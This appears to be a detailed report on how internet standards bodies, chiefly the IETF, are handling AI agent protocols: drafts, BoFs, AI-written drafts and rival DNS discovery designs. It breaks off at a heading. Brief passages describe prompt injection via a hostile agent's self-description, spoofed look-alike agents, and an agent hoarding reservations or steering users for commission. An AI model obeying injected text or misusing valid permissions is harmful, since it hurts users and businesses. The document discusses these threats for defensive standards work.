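# AI agent standards across internet-standards bodies: overlap, division of work and the question of a single body for agent safety

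## How internet standards are made, and what agent safety requires

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions on behalf of a person or organization, for example by calling a tool or contacting an online service. Agents from different companies increasingly have to interact, so they need common technical rules, such as a format for requests, a way to prove who is asking and a way to record what happened. Standards bodies publish such rules, and in 2026 many of them took up agents at once. They include the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open community that maintains most core internet protocols, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which does similar work for the web. Others are the Linux Foundation, through which companies pool their work on software; the FIDO Alliance, through which they pool their work on sign-in technology; the US National Institute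 of Standards and Technology (NIST); and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency.

Some of this work overlaps, and some problems fall outside every body's remit. Whether a single body could take charge of agent safety depends on what standards bodies can do and how much of safety is a matter for standards.

### From draft to standard at the IETF

The IETF has no formal membership. Anyone may take part, and people do so as individual engineers, not as delegates of their employers (Salz, 2026). *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Salz, 2026) and its companion, *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), consolidate two rulebooks from the 1990s. More than 20 later documents have amended those rulebooks, according to the charter of the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* group. Both new texts were still drafts in July 2026,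 but the procedure they describe is largely unchanged.

A proposal starts as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may post. It expires after six months unless the author replaces it. The IETF's *Internet-Drafts* page says that drafts do not necessarily have any standing unless, for instance, a working group adopts them. Warren Kumari, a long-time participant, has kept a nonsense draft alive since 2014 to make this point. The latest version, *Just because it's an Internet-Draft doesn't mean anything... at all* (Kumari, 2026), claims that pyramids are good for sharpening razor blades. The draft has gone through more than 20 revisions, and Kumari comments that "drivel which endures remains drivel". A news report that "the IETF is considering" an agent protocol may therefore be based only on a draft that one person posted.

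To get further, a proposal needs a working group that will take it on. If no suitable group exists, the proponents can ask for a "Birds of a Feather" session (BoF), a meeting where IETF participants find out whether a problem is clear enough, and interest broad enough, to justify a new group. An area director, one of the people who manage the IETF's seven subject areas, has to approve the session. A topic normally gets one BoF, occasionally two and never three. The steps can follow quickly. Krishnan (2026) posted the BoF request in *Agent Communication Protocols* on 17 May, it was approved by 11 June, and the session took place in Vienna on 23 July. Other BoFs are not intended to lead to a new group. In March 2026 the Internet Society listed one meant to coordinate the many efforts on communication between agents, including those outside the IETF.

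A new working group also needs a charter, which Salz describes as a contract between the group and the IETF to perform a set of tasks. The charter sets out what the group may and may not work on. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), made up of the area directors and the IETF chair, approves it with advice from the Internet Architecture Board. They consider whether the group would duplicate an existing one, whether another standards body is already doing the work, and whether the proponents want an open effort or only the IETF's endorsement of technology developed elsewhere. Overlap does not rule a group out, though Salz notes that splitting work often dilutes the available expertise. The proposed charter also goes to a mailing list that representatives of other standards bodies can follow, so they can learn of the group before it is formed. If the charter is approved, the IESG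 announces the new group, as it did on 23 October 2025 for a group on authenticating automated web visitors (*WG Action*, 2025).

Working groups make decisions by "rough consensus". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that this is a judgement about objections and depends little on how many people are on each side. The chair asks who cannot live with a proposal, and why. If the group has properly examined a technical objection and either answered it or decided that the flaw is worth accepting, the chair may declare rough consensus even if the objector remains unhappy. If nobody has answered the objection, a large majority is not enough. Resnick concludes that a hundred people for and five against might not be rough consensus, while five for and a hundred against might be. Voting would also be impractical because the IETF has no members and therefore no defined electorate.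 The show of hands at the July BoF on agent communication was therefore not binding.

When the working group considers a specification ready, it recommends the document to its area director. The steering group then issues a Last Call, a public comment period of at least two weeks, before approving or rejecting the document. Anyone who thinks the process or the engineering went wrong can appeal, ultimately to the Internet Architecture Board. The IETF publishes approved specifications in its permanent series, the Requests for Comments (RFCs).

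Many RFCs, including Resnick's, are only informational or experimental. A specification on the standards track begins as a Proposed Standard, which usually requires no working implementation. To become a full Internet Standard, it must remain a Proposed Standard for at least six months and have at least two independent implementations that work together, with widespread deployment.

Adoption is voluntary at every level. *The IETF is not the 'standards police'* (2021), an article from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, points out that the IETF does not enforce what it publishes. The worst a company risks by ignoring an RFC is being unable to connect with others, unless a law or contract requires compliance.

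The rules also limit what the IETF will do with outside technology. According to Salz and Bradner, it will not standardize its own "Internet version" of an existing outside specification without an explicit arrangement with the other party. A working group may develop such a specification further only if the original developer hands over control of changes. Both limits matter for agents because companies wrote the best-known agent protocols before the IETF had a group on the subject.

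### Four kinds of standards body

Other bodies differ from the IETF in who gets a seat and in what happens to the result.

| Kind of body | Who may take part | Who decides | Force of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open communities (IETF, W3C) | IETF: anyone, as an individual. W3C: anyone in its Community Groups; mainly member organizations and invited experts in its working groups | IETF: the steering group, on the basis of rough consensus. W3C: working groups by consensus, with review by members | Voluntary |
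| Company consortia (Linux Foundation funds, FIDO Alliance) | Paying member companies; outside contributors too in Linux Foundation open-source projects | Company boards on money and strategy; technical committees or maintainers on specifications | Voluntary, with market pressure; FIDO also certifies products |
| Formal international bodies (ISO/IEC, ITU) | ISO/IEC: national standards organizations and their experts. ITU: states, with companies and universities as further members | National members at ISO/IEC; mainly states at the ITU | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
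| Government agencies (NIST) | Agency staff write; the public and industry comment | The agency | Usually guidance; sometimes binding on government bodies and their suppliers |

W3C Community Groups are easy to start. According to the W3C's *Proposed Group* (2026) notice, an Agent Identity Registry Protocol group would launch as soon as five people supported it. Such a group is closer to an Internet-Draft than to an IETF working group, and implies about as little endorsement as a draft does.

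Nearly every other effort now has to take into account two protocols that began at single companies and later moved to a consortium. One of them, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects an agent to tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in 2024. An agent can use it to list what a server offers, read the descriptions and call a tool such as a calendar or a database. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, the version of 28 July 2026 made the protocol stateless, meaning that a server need not remember earlier requests to answer the next one.

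The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in 2025, lets one agent hand a task to another. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a machine-readable description of what it can do, and the protocol carries the task, its progress and its results between the agents. The Linux Foundation now hosts both A2A and MCP, with MCP in a fund called the Agentic AI Foundation.

### One restaurant booking, six functions

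*Agentic AI communications* (2026), an IETF blog post by Cisco engineer Cullen Jennings, gives a small example of what agents need from standards. The post expresses personal opinions, not an IETF position. In the example, someone travelling to a meeting in Shenzhen asks a chatbot for good restaurants, narrows the list, and then wants to book a table. The chatbot, acting as the diner's agent, has to contact another company's booking agent. The two agents agree on a date, a time and perhaps an outdoor seat. The diner may have to supply account details and a card, and can still cancel. Two people could easily arrange this by telephone, but it takes six separate functions when the agents are programs from companies that may never have dealt with each other.

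Discovery is how the diner's agent finds a booking agent and learns what it can do. Without trustworthy discovery, the agent may reach an impostor that sends it hidden instructions along with a list of free tables. This is prompt injection, in which a model treats an outsider's text as a command. Rosenberg and Jennings (2026), in *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols*, warn that a malicious agent could use it to gain access to whatever systems the other agent can reach. They also doubt that agents will often need discovery, since companies seldom give outside software access without a prior security arrangement. That seems right for a large booking platform, whose address the developer could build into the diner's agent, but it is less convincing for a family restaurant that runs its own agent.

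Once the agents are in contact, they need a shared way to state the task, pass on the context (four people, outdoors if possible) and report progress. Rosenberg and Jennings point out that some tasks cannot finish while the user waits, because a human at the other end has to approve something. Suppose the restaurant's manager doesn't approve the booking until the next morning. If the protocol has no way to mark a request as pending, the diner's agent may treat the silence as a refusal and book elsewhere, leaving the diner with two tables.

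Authentication checks who or what is making a request, and authorization determines what the requester may do. On the web, people commonly grant programs limited access through OAuth, an IETF standard. The service issues the program a token that covers certain actions, so the user doesn't have to reveal a password. The diner could let the agent make a reservation but not cancel existing ones. Without such limits, the diner has to give the agent access to the whole account, and one mistake or injected instruction can expose everything in it, including the saved card.

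Two difficulties remain even with OAuth. Rosenberg and Jennings ask, but do not answer, how a user can set limits for an agent whose possible tasks nobody has listed in advance. Permission may also pass from the diner to the diner's agent, then to the booking agent, and then to the restaurant's own system. This is a delegation chain, and the system at the end of it needs a way to check that the permission began with the diner and how much of it still holds.

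Attestation is signed evidence about what software or hardware is running, which another party can check. An audit record is a tamper-evident account of what an agent did, for whom and with what permission. Without such evidence, if a restaurant charges a fee for a missed booking and the diner denies having made it, nobody can establish whether the diner, the diner's agent or the booking agent is at fault. A simple log may not be enough, because the booking agent has no direct view of the diner and cannot tell a real "yes" from one that the diner's agent made up. Rosenberg and Jennings want cryptographic assurance that the "yes" is real. At the July BoF, according to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), Naveed Ihsanullah added that credentials expire. An audit record is therefore useful only if it leads to someone who is still answerable for the agent.

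Operations covers how people control agents while they run, by monitoring them, stopping them, withdrawing permission and approving important steps. Suppose the diner's flight is cancelled and the diner withdraws the agent's permission. If the withdrawal never reaches the booking agent, it may charge the deposit anyway. Pamela Dingle said in the same session that revoking a session is much harder than starting one, especially when the agent is no longer available.

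Rosenberg and Jennings would keep the language model out of the approval step. Ordinary program code would show the diner the details of the booking, collect the answer and send exactly those details onward. The IETF blog post raises the concern of prompt fatigue, where people who face too many confirmation requests may start to approve them without reading them.

Behavioural safety concerns whether an agent acts as its user and the public would want, even when it is correctly identified and authorized. The diner's agent might reserve tables at three restaurants to keep the options open, then drop two of them an hour before dinner. Every message would be well formed and every token valid, and the diner would get a good table, but the other two restaurants would lose an evening's trade on the tables they had held. An agent could also steer the diner towards places that pay its maker a commission.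 Rosenberg and Jennings claim that confirmation through ordinary code gives a "100% guarantee" that the system is doing what the user wants. That claim is too strong, because confirmation guarantees at most that the diner saw and accepted this booking, and cannot show which restaurants the agent left off the list.

The proposed charter before the July BoF put behavioural security out of scope. Altanai Bisht objected that a protocol could at least carry audit signals that applications might use to detect misuse. The objection has some force, because a record of the three reservations and two late cancellations, kept for billing disputes, is also the evidence that the agent behaved badly. But somebody still has to decide that holding three tables is wrong, which a message format cannot do.

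### Fragmentation, division of labour and experiment

Proponents at the July BoF argued that agent systems risk fragmentation without shared protocol work. Grace Rachmany replied in the meeting's chat that one could also call the situation early-phase experimentation. The disagreement is hard to judge without a fixed definition of "fragmentation".

Fragmentation means that several groups specify the same function in incompatible ways. In the restaurant case, this would happen if the diner's agent could express the diner's permission in only one format and the booking agent accepted only another. If every pair of *n* incompatible protocols needs its own translator, developers must build *n*(*n* − 1)/2 of them, which is 3 for three protocols and 45 for ten. Suhas Nandakumar, speaking as an implementer, complained at the BoF of this "n-squared" problem among dozens of agent frameworks. Overlap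 does not always cause fragmentation, because two groups may cover the same function and still agree on a common format, or one may adopt the other's.

Under a division of labour, groups specify different functions that are meant to fit together. This can look like duplication because every group has "AI" or "agent" in its description. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, compared the work at those two bodies and found less direct duplication than one might expect. For example, one IETF group is defining how publishers can state whether AI systems may use their content, but it does not try to establish which crawler is visiting. Another is working on how automated visitors prove who they are. Similarly, the IETF BoF request *Agent Communication Protocols* left extensions of existing IETF protocols to the groups that already maintain them. The weakness of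 this arrangement is that sometimes no group takes on a function. Ihsanullah asked the July meeting whether its planned analysis would cover lasting ownership of an agent or assume that some other group had it.

Early experimentation resembles fragmentation because both produce rival, incompatible designs for the same function. They differ in how much already depends on those designs. Two drafts without users are easy to abandon, and comparing them may be the best way to find out what works. Once two protocols are built into thousands of products, abandoning either is much harder.

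A planned standard announced in October 2026 is a borderline case. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* describes it as covering how a consumer's agent signs in to a business and what it may do there, which is almost the diner's situation. The partners, among them Shopify, Stripe and Walmart, had not yet published a first specification. Their design builds on OAuth and lets businesses connect through MCP. At that stage it was an experiment that partly reused other groups' work. It would become fragmentation if large merchants required it while others insisted on a scheme that could not work with it.

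## The growth of agent drafts at the IETF, and the first attempt to map them

Agent proposals began to reach the IETF in the spring of 2025. On 29 April, *New Draft* (Fenton, 2025) discussed one that proposed "agent://" addresses for agents. A week later, Rosenberg and Jennings posted the first version of their framework draft, which also surveyed the field. It sorted agent communication into three kinds: between people and agents, between agents and the programming interfaces of online services, and between one agent and another. They saw no clear need for new standards in the first, since people can already reach an agent by phone or chat. For the other two, they described MCP, A2A and Agntcy (a framework led by Cisco, where Jennings works) and noted that such efforts already partly overlapped.

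Interest grew quickly after that. At the July 2025 meeting in Madrid, a session that directs new proposals to suitable venues recommended a BoF for agent://, though one that would not form a group, according to the IETF (2025). Other proponents held side meetings, informal gatherings outside the official agenda. Jennings and Rosenberg held one at the next meeting, in Montreal, which 125 people attended in the room and about as many online, according to Jennings's post on the IETF blog. At the July 2026 meeting in Vienna, three of the five BoFs were about agents. RIPE Labs' *Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna* (2026), a preview of those sessions, described a year of "competing, overlapping protocols" and a growing number of drafts.

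### Counting the drafts

The IETF's online document tracker keeps a page of related drafts for each group, including groups that are only proposed. In March 2026, the page for *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* listed three drafts. In July, the page for *Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration (dmsc)* listed 18, and the one for *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* listed 12.

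These are counts of documents, and there were fewer separate proposals. The 12 agentproto entries have ten different titles, because two drafts appear under both an older and a newer file name. Two of the 18 DMSC entries also share a title. The counts also change as drafts expire, even when nobody posts a new one. Three other DMSC entries were about to expire, and *Problem Statement and Requirements for Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration (DMSC)* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026), another DMSC entry, was posted in March and expired in early September.

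The pages also miss many drafts. All 18 DMSC drafts have "dmsc" in their file names, but authors choose those names and can just as easily aim a draft about agents at another group. In the IETF directory of current drafts for 18 November 2026, agent drafts appear under the names of groups that deal with sign-in, software identity, attestation and tamper-evident records, and some appear under no group's name. The directory has no subject headings, and there does not seem to be a reliable total for agent drafts.

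Different authors often write drafts for the same function. An individual problem statement in the IETF archive sorts some of the drafts from 2025 and 2026 into identity, discovery, transport, routing, frameworks and audit. According to the statement, the vast majority run over HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages.

### Why drafts multiply

Anyone can post a draft without approval, and a company can then publicize it. On 4 June 2026 Identity Digital (2026), which runs a large portfolio of domain-name endings, issued a press release to announce that one of its divisions had submitted a draft called DNSid. The draft would tie each agent to an accountable owner through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. According to the release, the submission "opens a public comment and review process". Every Internet-Draft does this, but a reader could easily mistake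 it for a first stage of acceptance. Naveed Ihsanullah, who wrote the draft, asked the July BoF who would deal with the lasting ownership of agents, so the company had a technical concern as well as a marketing one.

Vendors also want to influence agent standards before they are settled. In Techzine's *Infoblox and GoDaddy to identify AI agents via DNS*, two companies that sell DNS and domain-name services present their proposals for finding and verifying agents as "open standards", although both were still drafts. They also call on cloud providers and agent platforms to join them at the IETF. Like Identity Digital, they would gain if agents came to depend on domain names, so they have good reason to publish before a different scheme is widely adopted. DNS may still be the right choice, since it already works across the whole internet.

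Internet-Drafts have also become easier to write, because a language model can now produce most of the text. A draft often runs to 20 or 30 pages of formal technical prose, and the effort of writing one used to discourage people with only a passing idea.

### Drafts written with AI

In February 2026 Nick Hilliard started a thread about AI "slop" on the IETF's general mailing list, and much of the argument was about disclosure. Bob Hinden liked the idea of requiring authors to say when they had used AI tools to write a draft, though probably not for emails. Brian Carpenter proposed asking authors on the submission form whether they had used AI and, if so, whether they had personally verified its output. He argued that if everyone had to answer, there would be no shame in admitting they had used AI.

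John Levine expected people who submitted the worst drafts to lie. Some might not know enough English to understand the rule, and others might have an employer who pays a bonus for publishing an RFC. Christian Hopps thought that people wanted the boxes as a filter, so that they could ignore unchecked machine-written text. He expected everyone to realize this, and thought that someone willing to post an unread document under their own name was unlikely to admit it. His own open-source project had decided not to ask, because it reviews every code submission and judges it on quality.

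The comparison with code is limited. An IETF working group also reviews a draft before adopting it, so a bad draft is unlikely to become a standard this way. But by then the draft has already taken up readers' time, and it can appear in a press release without any review.

The case for AI assistance came from people who had used it. Wilton (2026), in *AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups*, described a recent guidelines draft written mostly by AI. The model worked much faster than Wilton would have and probably produced a better first version. Wilton then corrected and improved the draft, and told the reviewers how it was made. Wilton favoured acknowledging substantial AI use in the document, but saw little point in Carpenter's second box because putting your name on a draft already means that you stand by it. Orie Steele (2026), then an area director but writing in a personal capacity,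 said in the same thread that a draft from a recent hackathon had used a lot of AI "and I think it shows". Steele suggested adding a section to name the models used.

Wilton was not sure that AI slop would become a real problem, since participants who post rubbish soon lose the respect of their peers. That should restrain people who have worked at the IETF for years, but it does little to deter newcomers with no reputation to lose, and the agent drafts have attracted many newcomers.

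By July the tone was more anxious. The IETF's agenda for 23 July had two talks on the subject, both in a research group that studies how standards get made. In *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation*, Nottingham told the group that AI-generated drafts were "flooding" working groups, that participants were sending long AI-assisted messages, and that some partly or fully autonomous bots seemed to be taking part. Chairs used to treat the effort behind a draft as a rough sign that its author was serious, but that sign is now less reliable. Nottingham also suggested that the IETF's openness may be a vulnerability, because the organization's authority depends on its pool of expertise and "it's hard to recommend taking serious work to a circus".

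Nottingham was not against AI tools and had built two. One lets a language model search IETF records, and the other gives it norms for taking part, including that a human must send each contribution and be able to defend it. AI can help busy people catch up on a group's discussions and can translate for those who don't work in English. But Nottingham doubted that tools would be enough, and asked whether the IETF should require disclosure of AI use or set drafts aside until a group had agreed on use cases. Setting drafts aside seems more promising, because it doesn't depend on authors being honest about how they wrote a draft.

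The slides contain no count of AI-generated drafts. In *Measuring AI authorship of IETF drafts*, the other speaker, Jiménez (2026), had tried to measure AI-like writing in 1,473 drafts on all subjects from January to April 2026. Jiménez calculated statistics such as word length and vocabulary from an excerpt of each draft, then gave the excerpt and statistics to four language models, which rated the prose for qualities such as depth and originality. Jiménez found that machine-like style was present but limited and did not seem to be growing, though it was early to say. Authors were probably using AI more often and editing the result before posting it.

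DMSC had the highest score of any group, with a median of 56% across 14 drafts, while a group that specifies a compact data format had 12%. Jiménez attributes the ranking to subject matter, since abstract architecture documents resemble AI prose more than byte layouts do. The method also more often flags writers whose first language isn't English. For both reasons, the DMSC score doesn't show that AI wrote half of the group's drafts. The result also doesn't contradict Nottingham, because a large number of well-edited AI drafts would score low on style and still take just as long to read.

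### The CATALIST meeting

The IETF first tried to survey the agent proposals on 18 March 2026 in Shenzhen, at a BoF called CATALIST. Farrel (2026) requested the session in *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (CATALIST)*, explaining that there had been many side meetings on agents and that clashes with the regular agenda made it hard to follow them all. The request ruled out forming a working group, choosing between competing proposals or defining a protocol too early. Participants would only share information and decide whether to keep meeting. The restriction was sensible, because nobody could fairly choose between six designs after hearing about each for ten minutes.

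Farrel limited the subject to communication between agents. Networks that carry AI workloads were out of scope, and so was the use of AI to run networks, because other parts of the IETF already dealt with both. Six efforts from inside the IETF then presented their work:

- AI Agent Protocols, on sessions between agents, calls to tools, human approval and limited access tokens. It later became the agentproto proposal.
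- AI Agent Discovery.
- Dynamic Multi-agents Secured Collaboration (DMSC).
- AI-Agent Network Requirements and Protocols, which included uses such as vehicles and robots on mobile networks.
- Agent Communication Interdomain Protocols, for traffic between separately run networks.
- A network architecture for the "AI ecosystem".

Work outside the IETF shared one ten-minute slot. The request named W3C, the Linux Foundation, the ITU's standards arm and 3GPP, the partnership that specifies mobile networks.

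A seventh topic, trust and authentication between agents from different organizations, was on Farrel's tentative agenda but not on the final one. The minutes in the IETF's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (CATALIST)* (2026) record Muhammad Usama Sardar's objection that security was too important to remove. The chairs encouraged the presenters to cover it in their own talks. A side meeting on agent security the next day attracted about 40 people on site and 60 online, according to minutes on an IETF mailing list. Peter Liu had warned at CATALIST that agent work was splitting into a security community and a non-security one, and dropping the topic from the agenda while discussing security at a side meeting probably did not reduce that split.

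Many speakers thought the proposals had come before any agreement on what was needed. Eric Rescorla was "still lost about the use case" for agent discovery. Dan Druta wanted the market to drive the requirements, and Linda Dunbar asked how an agent differs from an ordinary application. David Schinazi said the IETF is good at focused work on a particular problem and much less effective at paradigm shifts. Others worried about waiting too long. Lionel Morand said 3GPP would finish its study of agent protocols in September 2027 and would not write its own protocol, so it would be good to have an IETF one to refer to.

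Participants did not agree on how to coordinate with other bodies either. Jim Reid doubted that liaison statements, the formal letters that standards bodies send each other, were suitable. Arnaud Taddei pointed out that the ITU's security study group, unlike the IETF, has to work through its member states. In the closing poll, 100 people wanted an ongoing IETF activity to coordinate agent-to-agent work, 43 did not and 11 had no opinion.

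### The problem-space draft

The nearest thing to a map was a draft written for the meeting, *Problem Space Analysis of AI Agent Protocols in IETF* (Yao and Sarker, 2026). It compared A2A and MCP with what agents would need on the open internet, where they belong to different organizations and may have had no earlier contact. It found gaps in four areas but did not assign them to parts of the IETF. The slides for the meeting, *Agent Communications Gap Analysis and Way Forward* (Yao, Sarker and colleagues, 2026), suggested a part of the IETF that could handle each problem.

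| Problem | What A2A and MCP offered | Main gaps between organizations | Suggested home at the IETF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A2A has agent cards, but the client must know where to look. MCP users enter addresses by hand | Directories of unknown agents, signs of which organizations to trust, updates to old cards | Groups on DNS operations and general internet questions. Open-source protocols cover discovery within one organization |
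| Identity and authorization | Both use OAuth | Permission for a single task, limits on delegation, revocation, a standard log of who accessed what | OAuth and WIMSE, the group on identity for running software |
| Sessions | A2A tracks a task through states such as "working" and "input required" | Timeouts, recovery after a lost connection, a state for waiting on an outside system | Possibly a new group based on the AI Agent Protocols charter, alongside existing transport groups |
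| Mixed media | A2A carries text, images and streams. MCP is mainly for text | Sending large files in pieces, message order and priority | As for sessions |

According to Yao and Sarker, A2A has no session state for waiting on someone else's system. The restaurant booking that waits overnight for the manager would therefore stay marked as "working", and the diner's agent could not tell a slow approval from a stalled program.

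Yao and Sarker's map also dated quickly. They analysed the November 2025 version of MCP, which kept track of earlier requests within a connection, but the July 2026 version dropped this. The map contains little about safety. It has no place for attestation, and it covers malicious agents in two sentences recommending that the IETF investigate how to detect and limit prompt injection and spoofing. It does not cover agents that misuse valid permissions.

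### What came of it

In August, the IETF tracker still showed only one CATALIST meeting, despite the vote for ongoing coordination, and the number of related drafts on the IETF page had fallen from three to two. However, Cullen Jennings, Kehan Yao and Arashmid Akhavain, who gave three of the six talks in March, had joined forces and were among the proponents of agentproto in the IETF request for the July BoF. Discovery went to a separate effort, *Discovery of Agents With Names (DAWN)*, whose IETF charter page lists Farrel as one of its two chairs.

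The chairs' slides for the agentproto session, on the IETF site, left discovery to DAWN and identity to WIMSE, and kept sessions for agentproto. This was close to the division of labour on Yao's slides. The main difference was that discovery had its own effort, whereas Reid had recommended in Shenzhen that it go to the DNS operations group. CATALIST may not have contributed much to this division. Jennings, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI Protocols*, told the March meeting that they already expected to be ready for a group-forming BoF in July, and that existing groups such as OAuth could take some of the work.

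Some participants also began to supply the use cases that speakers had asked for. In May, *Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements* (Reddy, Sarker and Yao, 2026) set out to derive protocol requirements from examples of what agents do, and by 2 November it was on its eighth version. Another draft in the IETF archive proposes a taxonomy for matching use cases with working groups. Both are attempts to organize the other drafts.

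### W3C and the question of duplication

W3C's agent work has mostly taken place in Community Groups, which carry little endorsement. In 2025 participants set up an AI Agent Protocol Community Group to work on how agents find, identify and work with each other. Its work overlaps heavily with the IETF proposals. Another group, on machine learning in the browser, took up WebMCP, a proposal that would let a web page offer its functions to an agent as tools. WebMCP fits well at W3C because it depends on browsers.

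The IETF and W3C learn of each other's work partly through people who follow both. On 18 January 2026, Raggett (2026), who works at W3C, told a W3C mailing list that the IETF was preparing a group on agent protocols and described the three documents the group planned to write. Such messages can prevent accidental duplication, but they don't oblige either body to stop work that overlaps.

Flanagan's October 2026 comparison found less direct duplication between the two bodies than one might expect. It covers two functions on the IETF side. The Web Bot Auth group handles the authentication of automated visitors to websites, and the AI Preferences group (AIPREF) handles the expression of preferences about how AI systems may use content. For example, a publisher might not want AI companies to train models on its articles. AIPREF is working on a standard way to say so, either in HTTP or in robots.txt,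 a file in which websites leave instructions for automated visitors.

AIPREF does not enforce these preferences or check whether AI companies have respected them. Even with Web Bot Auth, a publisher could learn which company's crawler had visited but not what the company did with the articles.

Flanagan's finding is plausible for work of this kind, because both IETF groups have charters and the steering group checks for overlap before it approves a charter. Most agent proposals at the IETF are individual drafts, which go through no such check. Flanagan does not present the comparison as a complete map of AI standards, and covers discovery, which has many competing designs, in a separate article.

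## Finding other agents: DAWN and the competing discovery designs

Incompatible designs are easiest to see in discovery. *Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities* (Farrel, 2026), a request for a BoF on the subject, lists eight drafts as possible solutions. Several of them publish the same facts about an agent in different places, so a program that looks in only one place will miss agents listed in another.

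Most of the designs build on DNS. Before a browser opens bistro.example, it looks up the site's numerical address, which the domain's owner publishes as a DNS record. Other types of record hold other information. The designs differ in the type of record they use, the name they put it under and how a client checks the answer.

### How the designs work

Suppose a restaurant owns bistro.example and runs a booking agent that uses A2A. Under DNS for AI Discovery (DNS-AID), which Mozley, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *DNS for AI Discovery*, describe, the restaurant would publish a service-binding (SVCB) record, an existing type that holds connection details. In simplified form:

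```
booking.bistro.example.  SVCB 1 . (
    alpn="a2a"  port=443
    well-known=agent-card.json )
```

The record gives the agent's protocol, its port number and the file name of its agent card. It can also point to another company's servers, if the restaurant pays someone to host the agent. The diner's agent would use the record as follows:

1. It queries DNS for the SVCB record at booking.bistro.example.
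2. It checks the record's signature. Domain owners can sign their records with DNSSEC, a system in which a chain of signatures runs from the top of DNS down to each domain, so that a client can detect a forgery.
3. It may also request a TLSA record, which holds a fingerprint of the security certificate that the booking agent should present. If there isn't one, the client normally falls back on the certificate checks that browsers use.
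4. It connects to the booking agent, and the two start to exchange A2A messages.

If the client has the domain but not the agent's name, it looks up _index._agents.bistro.example instead. The answer leads to a list of the restaurant's agents, and the client picks one. DNS-AID does not specify a format for the list, so a client that can read one organization's list may be unable to read another's, even if both organizations follow DNS-AID.

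The form of DNS-AID names has changed. Help Net Security's *DNS-AID lets AI agents find and verify each other through DNS* (2026) gives the pattern _chatbot._mcp._agents.example.com, which includes the agent's protocol. In the draft of 27 May, names under _agents are optional aliases, and clients must try the plain name first.

A valid signature proves only that whoever controls the domain published the record. Mozley and colleagues warn that an authentic record may lead to a malicious agent, and that the agent's self-description may contain a prompt injection. The record can include a hash, a short code computed from the description, which reveals whether anyone has altered the text but gives no protection if the text was hostile from the start.

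*Agent Identity and Discovery (AID)* (Nemethi, 2026) proposes a different lookup. The restaurant would put a line of text in a TXT record, another existing record type, at the fixed name _agent.bistro.example. The line gives the agent's address, its protocol and a hint about how to sign in. AID also has its own security check, in which the agent proves its identity by signing a message.

Verisign, which runs .com, has a third approach. *DNS-Based Agent Naming (DAN)* (Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, 2026) proposes two new types of DNS record. One holds an agent's connection details and the other lists the names that have such records, according to Domain Brief's German newsletter article *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*. New types can fit the data exactly, but DNS providers have to support them first. That could be slow, since Mozley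 and colleagues already discuss a fallback for providers whose control panels don't support the existing SVCB type.

With A2A, the restaurant puts an agent card on its website at a standard path, /.well-known/agent-card.json, and a client that already has the domain name downloads it. This needs no change to DNS. Proposals for an agents.txt file, modeled on robots.txt, follow the same approach. A small business may find this easiest, because anyone who can edit the website can add a file.

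The Agent Name Service (ANS) is mainly a way to verify agents. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a registration authority, an organization that checks whether an applicant controls a domain, using the same automated test as many issuers of web certificates. The restaurant then gets an ordinary certificate for its domain and a second one for the exact version of its agent, such as ans://v1.0.0.booking.bistro.example. Every change to the software requires a new version number and a new registration.

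The authority also enters each registration in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can alter without detection. Independent discovery services can use the log to build searchable directories. A client can choose from three levels of checking: "bronze" covers the certificate, "silver" adds the fingerprint in DNS and "gold" adds the log entry.

Courtney and colleagues argue for ANS with the example of a company's payment agent that is told to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker has registered a domain that looks like the supplier's and has a valid certificate for it. A basic ANS registration would not prevent this fraud, because the attacker controls the look-alike domain and could register an agent there. Stronger evidence, such as an official identifier for the company behind the agent, is optional. The log also shows only which version the operator declared,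 and the operator could be running a different one.

In other designs, a registry does the searching. In *AGTP Agent Discovery and Name Service* (Hood, 2026), a client sends a query to a governed name service, which returns a ranked list of matching agents. This suits a diner who wants any restaurant with a free outdoor table, because the search doesn't have to start from a domain, as it does with DNS-AID and AID. But the registry's operator decides which restaurants appear first.

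Hood also abbreviates this service to ANS. *Agent Name System (ANS)* (Song and Yuan, 2026), a draft that expired in September, uses the same abbreviation. A product that advertises "ANS support" could therefore support any of three unrelated systems.

### Two designs and one restaurant

DNS-AID and AID both use DNS to show where a domain's agent is, but a client built for one cannot use the other's records. The table shows what happens if the restaurant publishes its booking agent under only one of them.

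| What the diner's agent supports | Where it looks | Restaurant uses only DNS-AID | Restaurant uses only AID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS-AID only | SVCB record at booking.bistro.example, or the index at _index._agents.bistro.example | Finds the agent and can check the signed record | Finds nothing |
| AID only | TXT record at _agent.bistro.example | Finds nothing | Finds the agent and can ask it to prove its identity |
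| A2A agent cards only | Standard path on bistro.example | Finds the agent only if the card is also on the main website | Same |

An empty result looks the same as the result for a restaurant that has no agent. The diner's agent would report that it can't book a table there, and neither the diner nor the restaurant would learn why. If the diner entered the booking agent's address by hand, an AID client could connect, but it would have no AID record for its identity check. A client that requires ANS would reject the agent under either design because the restaurant has no registration.

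The restaurant can solve this by publishing under both designs, because the records have different names and don't conflict. Supporting ten designs would take ten entries, compared with the 45 translators needed for ten message protocols. Fragmentation is therefore easier to work around in discovery than in communication between agents.

Still, if the restaurant moves its agent to a new host and updates only one record, some clients will keep going to the old address, which somebody else may control by then. A family restaurant will also probably use whatever its website provider supports rather than compare DNS drafts.

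### Designs that fit together

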